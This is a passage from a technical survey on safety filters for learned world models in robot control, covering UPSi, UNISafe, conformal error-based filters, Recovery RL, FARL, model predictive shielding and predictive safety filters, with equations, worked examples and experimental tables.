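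Some planners search by following the gradient of the predicted score. Attackers use the same technique to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that such a planner can drive a world model into latent states it rarely or never encountered in training, where its errors are large. The paper proposes running the planner, correcting the trajectories it produces, and training the model on the corrected trajectories.

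Planners that sample plans at random and concentrate on the best ones have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two of these planners, CEM and MPPI, on published latent world models. In one comparison of three cases, 52%, 16% and 7% of the final plans were adversarial. With actions clipped to a limited range, the figures were 37%, 16% and 1%.

The search can also happen during training. The safety value's equation contains a maximum over actions, so a critic and recovery policy trained inside a world model search for the action the model scores as safest. If the model overestimates the safety of an unfamiliar action, the recovery policy learns to use it.

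Frauenknecht and colleagues bound how far the real return can fall below the predicted return. The bound grows with the length of the rollout and with the model's worst error in the region where the planner uses it. A builder can therefore reduce it by shortening the lookahead, at the risk of missing distant dangers, or by keeping the planner out of regions where the model is inaccurate.

### UPSi keeps the whole plan where the ensemble agrees

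UPSi, the predictive safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, takes the second approach. It first computes how certain the ensemble is about each state and action. Let $\bar\Sigma$ be the noise covariance estimated from the whole ensemble, $\hat\Sigma$ the spread of the networks' means, and n the number of state variables. The certainty measure is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma)^{-1}\right]$$

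which is the share of the total uncertainty that comes from noise, averaged over the state variables. It is 1 when the networks agree exactly and approaches 0 when disagreement dominates. If the car's speed has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the networks' means spread by 0.05 m/s, the measure for speed is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. If the means spread by 0.2 m/s, it drops to 0.2. UPSi required at least 0.9 in two of its test tasks and 0.7 in the third.

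Because the measure is a ratio, the same threshold allows different errors in different systems. On a smooth track with noise of 0.01 m/s, a disagreement of only 0.02 m/s also gives 0.2, so the filter would reject predictions that are accurate enough for any practical purpose. In a very noisy system, it would allow a large disagreement.

UPSi then predicts a tube instead of a single path. Around each predicted state it places an ellipsoid that should contain every state the real system could reach. In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval, and its radius follows the rule

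$$r_{k+1} = |F|\,r_k + w_k + c_k$$

Here F is the factor by which the dynamics multiply a small deviation, $w_k$ is the largest possible noise in one step, and $c_k$ covers the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear. This has the same form as the rule for compounding error, but UPSi computes it separately for each plan, so a plan through noisy or unstable states gets a wider tube. A feedback controller that corrects deviations can reduce F and keep the tube narrow.

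UPSi searches for a plan as other predictive safety filters do, except that the whole tube must respect the safety limits and stay where g is above the threshold. This prevents the planner from choosing a plan because of an error in a region where the ensemble's predictions are unreliable. Instead of using a learned critic, UPSi requires the last ellipsoid to lie inside a terminal set. This set starts as a region where a controller supplied by the builder keeps the system safe, and it grows as UPSi finds safe plans from new states.

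Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state if the ensemble has negligible bias and doesn't underestimate the noise wherever g is above the threshold. With further assumptions about the terminal set and the tubes, they also prove recursive feasibility, meaning that a filter with a safe plan now will find one at every later step. They checked the tube on Cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, and all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside it. For this check, they trained the model on 30,000 runs and used the system's true constants in the calculation.

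They also used UPSi to protect a reinforcement learning agent during training, and compared it with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter that has no certainty constraint. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to balance the pole and to fly a drone to a target height, with eight random seeds each. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest seed:

| Task | Training steps with no valid plan, UPSi | Same, XMPSC | Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | Same, XMPSC |
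|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cartpole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

UPSi reduced constraint violations during training compared with XMPSC, most clearly on Cartpole and Drone, and the agents did about equally well at their tasks. Part of the improvement probably comes from UPSi intervening more often. On the drone, it changed at least 81% of the actions, although many of those changes may have been tiny.

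The filter in these training tests differed from the one in the proofs. It left out the term $c_k$, used no feedback controller, and checked certainty only along the centre of the tube. The noise bound covered a nominal 95% of outcomes on Cartpole but only 70% on Pendulum and 40% on Drone. The safety limits were soft, so the planner could break them by accepting a large penalty. If the filter found no valid plan, it continued with the last valid one, and when that ran out, it passed the agent's action through unchanged. The results therefore support UPSi as a practical heuristic, but the guarantee applies to a version that nobody has yet tested on these tasks.

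### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

UPSi rules out uncertain plans while the filter runs. A builder can also train the critic to avoid uncertainty. UNISafe, the filter of Seo and colleagues, does this by changing the margin inside a latent world model to

$$\tilde l = \min\{\, l(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u) \,\}$$

where z is the latent state, u is the ensemble's disagreement about the step that led there, ε is now a threshold on that disagreement, and κ is a positive scaling constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the model reached it by an unfamiliar step. The critic then learns the usual safety value with this margin. It gives low scores to states from which the robot can't avoid unfamiliar territory, and the recovery policy learns to steer away before the robot gets there.

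UNISafe measures disagreement as the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the difference is zero, so noise alone doesn't raise u. The measure has to compare predictions for a given state and action, because an unfamiliar action can lead to a familiar-looking latent state. In tests with the simulated car, a critic built with a detector that used only the predicted latent state recognised 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for one built with UNISafe's measure.

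Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level of disagreement that all but a small share of its steps stay below, then choose a threshold above that level for most trajectories. This limits how often the filter calls a familiar step unfamiliar. The calibration data contains only familiar steps, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong predictions fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

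In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without making the top one fall. Each method started from 1,000 random positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe (no uncertainty) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

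LatentSafe is the same kind of filter with a margin for known failures only. The filter in the last row uses a measure that doesn't separate noise from gaps in what the model has learned. It had slightly fewer failures than the standard version, but the arm often ran out of time because the filter also reacted to harmless randomness. UNISafe still failed in a fifth of its runs. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

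*All Models are Wrong* describes Dyna-SAuR, which uses the same idea with measured states. It trains a filter policy to avoid both failures and the region where the ensemble disagrees, which shrinks as the robot collects data. Dyna-SAuR had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit expected failures during training, but it has no formal guarantee either.

### Measuring the error instead of predicting it

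All these methods assume that an ensemble's members will disagree when their predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal object that the members can all make the same mistake, as in their example of a car driving over a slippery patch. The disagreement in UNISafe's ensemble stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the ordinary ground. Every network had trained on the same 1,500 trajectories, none of which included a slippery patch, so their predictions agreed on the wrong speed.

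Cao and Bansal instead wait for the next observation and measure how wrong the model was. At every control step, their filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new image and computes the distance between the resulting latent state and the one the model had predicted.
2. It adds this error to a record of past errors and uses the record to choose a radius.
3. It predicts the next latent state for the proposed action and draws a ball of that radius around it.
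4. It searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to decide whether to switch to the recovery policy.

The ball grows with the model's errors, so the filter behaves almost normally when the model is accurate and intervenes earlier as accuracy falls.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. The filter aims for a share α of errors to exceed the radius, and it keeps a running level $\alpha_t$ that it updates after each step:

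$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{miss}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is roughly the $1 - \alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the recorded errors. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each other step raises it by 0.01. The level stays steady when one error in five exceeds the radius. A separate limit, calibrated on recorded trajectories, keeps the ball from growing large enough to include latent states that make no physical sense. The filter starts with the radius at this limit and reduces it as it collects data.

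They prove a bound on how often the error can exceed the radius. With the settings from their simulated arm, the fraction of steps where this happens is at most 0.30 + 17/N with 95% probability, where N is the number of steps. In a 100-step episode, the error could therefore exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps. The bound also assumes that the new trajectory resembles the calibration data, which may not hold once the recovery policy takes over. Because the bound covers prediction errors rather than collisions, the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

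The measured error rose sharply as the car entered the slippery patch, and the filter steered the car away in time. The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. With only the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other methods. Cao and Bansal then doubled or halved the model's 0.1 s time step, or delayed its observations by two or four steps. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept treating the arm's situation as unfamiliar.

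Cao and Bansal tested four filters, including their own, on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each filter under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while the other two mostly didn't. When the observations were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many throws as theirs. The replays continued regardless of what the filter did, so they can't show whether a robot would get stuck after an intervention.

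This approach responds only after the filter has made a bad prediction, so it offers little protection when the first bad prediction is fatal.

### Calibrated tubes from camera images

Nath and colleagues measure the model's errors before deployment. Their planner, SLS², chooses the whole plan instead of filtering another controller's actions, and it has no safety critic. Like UPSi, it plans with tubes, but it works from images and sizes the tubes using recorded errors rather than ensemble agreement.

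One network predicts an ellipsoid that gives the shape of the likely error for each latent state and action. Conformal calibration then scales these ellipsoids using errors on held-out data. If each step's ellipsoid fails to contain the error with probability at most δ/T, the ellipsoids contain the error at every step of a T-step plan with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% coverage over 20 steps, the limit is 0.25% per step, and calibration needs at least 399 held-out transitions to give a finite ellipsoid.

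The planner combines the one-step ellipsoids into a tube. To keep the tube narrow, it plans a feedback controller along with the actions. A learned classifier marks the latent states that violate the safety constraint, with a threshold calibrated on known violations. The tube must avoid those states and stay within a region that contains most of the calibration data.

The guarantee assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning roughly that both come from the same distribution. Model exploitation could violate this assumption, because a planner may steer toward states where the errors are unusually large. Keeping the tube near the calibration data reduces this risk but does not remove it. The theorem also assumes that deviations from the plan follow linear dynamics, whereas UPSi allows for curvature.

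Nath and colleagues compared the planner with versions of itself without tubes, and with a latent-state filter that uses a learned safety value. Each had about 35 start and goal positions per task. The table gives the share of runs that respected the constraint:

| Method | Arm with a joint limit | Cube below a height limit | Rope around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
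| No tube, plan stays near the data | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| No tube, no such limit | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Filter with learned safety value | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tube accounts for most of the gain. Staying near the data helped slightly with the cube but not with the rope. The learned safety value did worse than no constraint at all on the rope, because it failed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. All these results come from simulation, and the trials on real robot arms used the planner without its safety constraints.

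### When the model and critic are wrong together

If the lookahead and the critic each independently missed 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% would get past both. But a critic trained on the model's predictions also learns the model's errors, so in the worst case both miss the same actions and 10% get through.

ACoFi, another filter in Cao and Bansal's comparison, becomes more cautious when the critic's output is higher than the target given by the critic's training equation. When the car was on the slippery patch, this warning signal stayed at zero for several steps because the critic's output was consistent with its target, since both came from the same wrong model.

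Cao and Bansal's own filter brings in outside information by comparing predictions with real images, but it still depends partly on the model. The encoder takes the model's prediction as an input, so a wrong prediction can influence the latent state that is supposed to reveal the error. The filter also relies on the critic trained inside the same inaccurate model.

The car with overestimated brakes shows why that matters. The model predicts coasting exactly, and one step of braking produces an error of only 0.1 m/s in speed and almost none in distance. If the car coasts from 10.5 m from the wall, the critic from the 6 m/s² model scores the resulting state at +1.17 m, but the true value is −0.5 m. The lowest score within a ball of radius 0.1 around that state is still about +0.97 m. The filter would reject the action only if the radius were about 0.6 or more, because the critic's error builds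 up over the whole braking distance, while the filter measures the model's error over a single step.

A critic trained on recorded transitions avoids this link if the recordings come from the real system. FAITH trains its critic on recorded transitions, but they came from a simulator. A builder could combine a critic trained on real recordings with a separately trained world model, but would need real recordings of dangerous situations, which the world model was partly meant to replace.

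## Checking the proposed action and switching to a recovery policy

The way to combine a model and a critic that needs the least computation is to simulate the proposed action with the model, score the result with the critic, and switch to a recovery policy if the score is too low. The filter evaluates one candidate action per step and always uses the same recovery policy as the fallback.

### The switching rule

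In a latent world model f, with current latent state z and threshold δ, the rule is

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } V(f(z, a_{\text{nom}})) > \delta \\ \pi_{\text{rec}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal policy's action and $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, learn both V and $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ inside the world model.

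V scores states, so the filter needs the model's prediction to judge an action before the system takes it. The car in the braking example loses 1 m of safety value with every step it coasts at 10 m/s. A filter that scored only the present state would need a threshold of about 1 m to start braking in time. With an exact model and critic, the one-step rule works with a threshold of zero.

The H-step version computes $x_1 = f(x_0, a_{\text{nom}})$ and then $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi_c(x_k))$, where $\pi_c$ is the policy that the filter assumes will act after the first step. The score S is the lower of the smallest margin along this trajectory and the critic's value at its end, and the filter accepts the proposed action if S > δ. The one-step rule has no such policy inside the model, but V is the value under the safest behaviour from the predicted state onward, which in practice means the recovery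 policy. If $\pi_c$ is also the recovery policy, recovery would still work after any accepted action. If $\pi_c$ is the nominal policy, the filter tests whether that policy would stay safe without intervention. It can then accept a state from which the recovery policy would fail, which leaves no working fallback if the nominal policy later does something unexpected.

When the model and critic are exact and the recovery policy always picks the safest action, the rule keeps the system safe. Suppose V(x) ≥ 0 and δ is zero. If the filter accepts the proposal, the next state has a positive value. If it rejects it, the recovery policy picks the action with the highest next value, which is at least V(x) by the safety value's equation. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a similar result for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen over time.

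When its components are learned, the filter can make a mistake either by accepting the proposed action or by switching to the recovery policy. It also never checks the recovery action, so it may replace a proposed action with one the critic would score even lower. Scoring both actions and choosing the higher-scoring one would require only one more prediction.

### Recovery RL

Earlier filters also switched to a backup controller, but they required approximate dynamics or exact constraints in advance. Thananjeyan and colleagues learned both the trigger and the recovery policy from data in their 2020 method, Recovery RL. The trigger is the failure critic F(s, a), applied directly to the proposed action. If F is at most a threshold ε, the robot executes the action; otherwise, the recovery policy takes over for that step. Srinivasan and colleagues had used the same kind of critic to reject risky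 actions and resample from the task policy until one passed. A separate recovery policy can still help when all the task policy's likely actions are risky.

Thananjeyan and colleagues began training with recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided a gripper toward the target block and added noise near the block, so the gripper often knocked blocks over. The datasets held 6,000 to 20,000 transitions, of which about 2% to 17% were violations. The critic and the recovery policy learned from this data first, then kept learning while the robot practised its task. Skipping the first stage hurt performance badly, much more than skipping the later updates did. On one block task, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good results.

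Recovery RL has two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest F. The model-based kind learns a dynamics model and uses MPC to find the action sequence that minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} F(\hat s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

where $\hat s$ are predicted states. The critic is thus a cost at every predicted step, and H was between 5 and 15. The model was an ensemble of five networks for measured states and a latent model for images. In both versions, the critic alone detects the danger, and the lookahead only helps to choose the way out. The paper's supplement suggests using the model for the check too, by looking one or k steps ahead for risky states and actions. That variant is close to the H-step rule, but the experiments did not include it.

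Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in simulation on four navigation tasks, one of them using images, and two tasks in which a gripper had to extract a red block without toppling any blocks. They scored each method by dividing its task successes by its violations, after adding one to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the block tasks, only the planning version clearly beat earlier methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

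Recovery RL also ran on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use images from an overhead camera to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL did about three times as well as the next best method. The robot used only the model-free recovery policy, so this result is not evidence for planning with a learned model.

The supplement also reports how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened:

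| Task | Model-free recovery | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

In the maze and the simpler block task, the critic had nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avert it. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation. The high percentages may partly reflect late warnings, because the table counts a violation after a late warning as a failure of the recovery policy. A failure that is certain to happen in n steps scores γⁿ, and in the maze γ was 0.5 and ε was 0.15. A perfectly trained critic would therefore trigger recovery only two steps before a certain crash, since 0.5² (0.25) is above ε but 0.5³ (0.125) is below it. The same calculation gives five steps for the surgical robot and six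 for planned recovery in the simpler block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the trigger to call a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. Later methods changed the trigger. Latent safety filters apply a safety value to a predicted state, while FARL drops the long-range critic.

### FARL predicts a few steps and counts failures

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, wanted to improve pre-trained robot policies by practice without the breakages that usually come with it. Their method, FARL, rolls a learned latent world model forward under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures:

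$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma^{\,i}\, c(z_i, a_i)$$

Here c is the model's prediction of whether a state and action violate the constraint. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts. Li and colleagues call this a safety critic based on a world model, but no critic evaluates the last state, so a failure just beyond step H adds nothing to the sum. The world model learns a task value during training to improve its latent states, but the check does not use it.

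The recovery policy learns from demonstrations. In simulation, Li and colleagues used 120 scripted recoveries per task, plus 20,000 to 200,000 transitions from failed runs to train the world model. On the real robot, a person controlled the arm remotely. According to a workshop version of the paper, this person identified when the robot was approaching a failure and demonstrated the correction. Recording the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The recovery policy and the world model then stayed fixed while the task policy practised.

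Over a million practice steps on each of four simulated tasks, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than the same learning method without a filter. Li and colleagues also swapped out each half of the filter in turn, which gave these numbers of failed episodes:

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
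| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The short rollout beat the critic on every task, most clearly with the rolling ball. On the vase task, the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Li and colleagues did not test a rollout with the critic at its end, so the table can't show whether combining the two would work better than using either alone.

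Planned recovery performed worse than a learned recovery policy in FARL's comparison, but better on Recovery RL's block tasks. Two differences could explain this. FARL's recovery policy was trained to imitate expert demonstrations, while Recovery RL's model-free version learned only from the critic. FARL's planner also maximized return among plans it predicted to be safe, while Recovery RL's planner minimized risk.

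On a real Franka arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average over three tasks with 50 practice episodes each. This figure counts failed steps, so longer failures count for more. The evidence that FARL speeds up learning is much weaker. Li and colleagues report an 11.3% higher return on average, but FARL already had the higher return on all three tasks before practice began, and on the ball task its return then rose by 60 points, compared with 103 without the filter.

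### Checking that a backup controller can still recover

Recovery RL and FARL use neural networks both to decide when to switch and to recover, so neither guarantees safety. Model predictive shielding provides a guarantee by using a simple backup controller, on the same principle as the rollout filter of Oh and colleagues. The shield accepts an action only if the next state is recoverable, meaning that the backup controller can bring the system from that state to a known invariant set within N steps without failing.

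The guarantee normally requires knowing the dynamics exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn them instead. The Gaussian process predicts a mean and a variance for the next change in state, and the variance grows where training data is scarce. Like UPSi, the shield turns this uncertainty into an ellipsoid around each predicted state. The proposed action passes if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. That set takes the place of the critic at the end of the lookahead, but the designer must supply it in advance, along with a linear backup controller that keeps the system inside it.

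The builder also sets a risk tolerance for each step, and the risks add up over an episode. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the system stays safe with at least 90% probability if the Gaussian process is well calibrated and the likely states are close to normally distributed. Calculating the ellipsoids directly takes far less computation than sampling possible futures, which would need about 46,000 rollouts per check for 99% confidence at that tolerance.

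The shield had some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, but by the end it had none on any of ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. Among the methods without violations, it had the highest or joint highest return on seven tasks, even though two of its rivals used exact dynamics. On a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a set speed, the shield scored only 31 points. The best rival without violations scored 65, and a method that limits only the average rate of violations scored 152 with a safety probability of 98%.

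### Recovery that is safe but gets nowhere

One of the ten tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The Gaussian-process shield intervened at every step, and the robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and its small invariant set, since a linear controller built around a standing pose can't be used to certify a hop as safe.

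The car can also get stuck if its nominal policy keeps driving toward the wall and its recovery policy only brakes. It stops just short of the wall and stays there.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the backup controller for the safety check but no longer let it choose the recovery action. When the proposed action fails the check, a planner looks for the action sequence that maximises

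$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n Q_{\text{task}}(s_n, a_n)$$

subject to the condition that the planned states are recoverable. The robot takes the first action of this plan and repeats the whole procedure at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the backup controller acts. Instead of stopping in front of an obstacle, the robot can therefore steer around it.

This lookahead ends with a task value that the policy learned in training, not a safety value. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on it, because each of the three possible actions leads to a recoverable state: the proposal because it passed the check, the plan because of its constraint, and the backup action because the backup controller was already bringing the robot to safety. If random numbers replaced the learned value, the robot would wander but wouldn't crash. The guarantee does depend on the dynamics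 model, which Banerjee and colleagues assume is perfect and deterministic. A wrong model could classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable.

Apart from the planner's own search error, a recovery action can lose at most 2Bγⁿ in task reward, where B is the largest error in the task value at the states n steps ahead. This bound shrinks exponentially with n, but slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the five-step plans used in the main experiments, γⁿ is still 0.95. In practice, five-step planning did much better than one-step planning on the hardest task, while nine-step planning sped up learning but led to the same final performance.

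In that task, two thick circular walls rotate around the goal, each with one small opening. Plain model predictive shielding pushed the robot back out whenever it tried to enter the first opening, and most runs never got past that point. The shield triggered about 240 times per episode of at most 500 steps, and the average return was −0.9. With the planner, the shield triggered 24 times per episode and the average return was 13.0. Across all eight tasks with moving obstacles, the paper's table lists averages of about 21 triggers per episode with the planner and 90 without. The paper's text lists 24.7 and 124.1, but the table matches the 76% reduction stated in the introduction. The gain was much smaller for a two-wheeled robot among circling obstacles, where triggers fell from 145 to 105.

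### Choosing the threshold

A threshold above zero allows for errors in the critic and the model. Suppose that the car's critic can be 0.3 m too optimistic and that a one-step prediction can be off by 5 cm in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed. At 10 m/s, the speed error changes the stopping distance by about 0.2 m. In the worst case the errors add up to 0.55 m, so with a threshold of 0.55 m, full braking can still stop the car in time after any accepted action. At lower speeds, the same threshold is stricter than it needs to be. If the recovery policy performs worse than the critic assumes, for example by braking late, the threshold must cover that too.

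A builder can also choose the threshold from recorded data, by raising it until the filter rejects every recorded action that led to failure. The filter may then reject many safe actions too, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) shows that the latent state sets a minimum on how many. An encoder that discards relevant details can give a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike. The paper calls the share of safe transitions affected in this way the overlap, and proves that a filter that rejects every recorded unsafe transition must also reject at least this share of the safe ones. If 120 of 1,000 safe transitions have the same latent states as unsafe ones, such a filter needlessly rejects at least 12% of safe transitions, whatever its threshold or critic. To lower this minimum, the builder has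 to change the latent state, either by including safety labels in the world model's training or by adding a separate encoder trained on those labels.

Recorded data also can't provide a threshold for conditions it doesn't include, such as the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's tests.

Recovery RL was fairly insensitive to the threshold ε. On the simpler block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues varied ε with γ fixed and still got few violations and good task performance, while methods that mix risk into the task objective were sensitive to the penalty weight.

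### Switching back and forth

A hard switch can also make the system oscillate. Suppose the car's recovery policy reverses once the car has stopped. Reversing raises the safety value until driving forward passes the check again. The nominal policy then returns to the boundary, and the cycle repeats. Noise in the critic's scores near the threshold can cause much faster switching. A common remedy in control engineering is hysteresis, which here means using two thresholds. For example, the recovery policy takes over below 0.5 m and gives control back only above 1 m. This slows the cycle but can't end it, because the nominal policy still heads toward states the filter blocks.

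A nominal policy that is still learning could learn to stop proposing unsafe actions, but when the filter intervenes, the next state depends on the recovery action, so the policy doesn't see what its own proposal would have done. Recovery RL records the outcome under the proposed action, as if the robot had executed it. Without this relabelling, the policy kept proposing the same unsafe actions and rarely completed its task. FARL records the recovery action that the robot executed. Banerjee and colleagues do that too, but they also add an entry that gives the rejected proposal a large penalty, so their policy can learn both to avoid the proposal and to imitate the planner. Their filter intervened steadily less often during training. With plain shielding, interventions often became more frequent, because the policy explored less over time and headed more directly for the blocked path.

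Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that the switch itself is the problem. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same recovery action and the same outcome, so a learning algorithm can't tell which of them was closer to being acceptable. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

$$\tilde a = (1 - \lambda)\, a_{\text{nom}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}}$$

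The weight λ grows from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. The blend also reduces the random variation that a learning policy adds to its actions, because it multiplies the standard deviation by 1 − λ. To choose λ, AutoSafe starts from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the safety margin under the nominal action, measured relative to the threshold, and the margin m of the safe action. The smallest sufficient weight is

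$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{m - \mu + \beta\sigma}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where β depends on the accepted risk. With μ = 0.1 m, σ = 0.2 m, m = 0.5 m and an accepted risk of 5%, for which β is about 1.64, λ is 0.31. The robot then follows the nominal policy for the most part but is already moving toward the safe action. A hard switch based on the average margin would not have reacted yet.

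Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on simulated control tasks and a real cart with a pole. They report that it was about as safe as standard filters and made learning smoother. The method needs a trusted safe controller that covers the whole state space, which is hard to build for a complicated robot. Its formula also assumes that the margin changes linearly between the nominal action and the safe action. If the nominal action swerves left around an obstacle and the safe action swerves right, an even blend of the two drives the robot straight into it. AutoSafe can still check particular actions and override them outright, but an override is a hard switch.

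## Searching for a replacement plan with the critic at its end

A filter that switches to a recovery policy can choose only between the proposed action and the recovery action, which may be far more drastic than the situation requires. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a sequence of actions that starts close to the proposed action and ends in a safe state.

### The predictive safety filter problem

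At every control step, the filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \|a_0 - a_{\text{nom}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,a_k),\quad l(x_k) \ge 0,\quad a_k \in \mathcal{A},\quad x_H \in \mathcal{S}$$

for every k from 0 to H − 1. Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains the allowed actions, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the terminal set, which comes with a controller that avoids failure from every state in it. Only the first action counts in the objective, so the planner can choose all the later ones purely for safety. One more constraint keeps the plan inside the region where the model is accurate, which is also the purpose of UPSi's certainty threshold.

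When the car is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and its nominal policy proposes to coast, a switching filter would brake at the full 5 m/s². The search finds that braking at about 2.5 m/s² for one step is enough if full braking follows. This gentler correction uses up the car's entire half-metre reserve, so the safety value after that step is exactly zero and the car must brake fully from then on. Changing the proposal as little as possible tends to bring the system right to the edge of the terminal set, where a small error in the set matters most.

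The solver can also fail to find a plan, even if it found one at the previous step. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter then shortens the horizon by one step and tries again. The unused part of the last full plan still ends in $\mathcal{S}$, so it solves the shorter problem. If the full problem stays unsolvable, the horizon keeps shrinking until the system reaches $\mathcal{S}$ and the terminal controller takes over. With an exact model, one successful plan at the start is enough to keep the system safe forever.

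When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan. This leaves room for a tube, much like the one in UPSi, that contains the real state with a chosen probability.

### A cost, a constraint or a condition at every step

When no terminal set is known, a learned critic can replace it. The planner can use the critic as a terminal cost by adding a penalty to the objective, such as w · max{0, −V(x_H)} with weight w, or as a terminal constraint by requiring V(x_H) ≥ 0. It can also impose the barrier condition V(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − c) V(x_k) at every step of the plan, which limits how fast the safety value may shrink.

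The braking car example shows how they differ. In the table, the objective is the squared change to the proposed action, the penalty weight is 10, and c is 0.2. The last two columns assume a critic that is 0.3 m too optimistic in every state.

| Use of the critic | First braking, exact critic | True value afterwards | First braking, optimistic critic | True value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
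| Terminal cost | 1.0 m/s² | −0.29 m | 1.0 m/s² | −0.30 m |
| Terminal constraint | 2.5 m/s² | 0 m | 1.0 m/s² | −0.30 m |
| Condition at every step | 4.5 m/s² | +0.40 m | 4.2 m/s² | +0.34 m |

The terminal cost leads to a crash even when the critic is exact, because the planner accepts some penalty to stay closer to the proposal. With a weight above about 25, it would choose the same braking as the terminal constraint. When a penalty grows in proportion to the violation, there is generally a weight above which the solver removes the violation completely if it can. But that weight varies from state to state, and the builder doesn't know it in advance. The advantage of the terminal cost is that the solver always has an answer. If the critic is too pessimistic, a terminal constraint can rule out every plan, while a penalty still lets the solver choose the least bad one.

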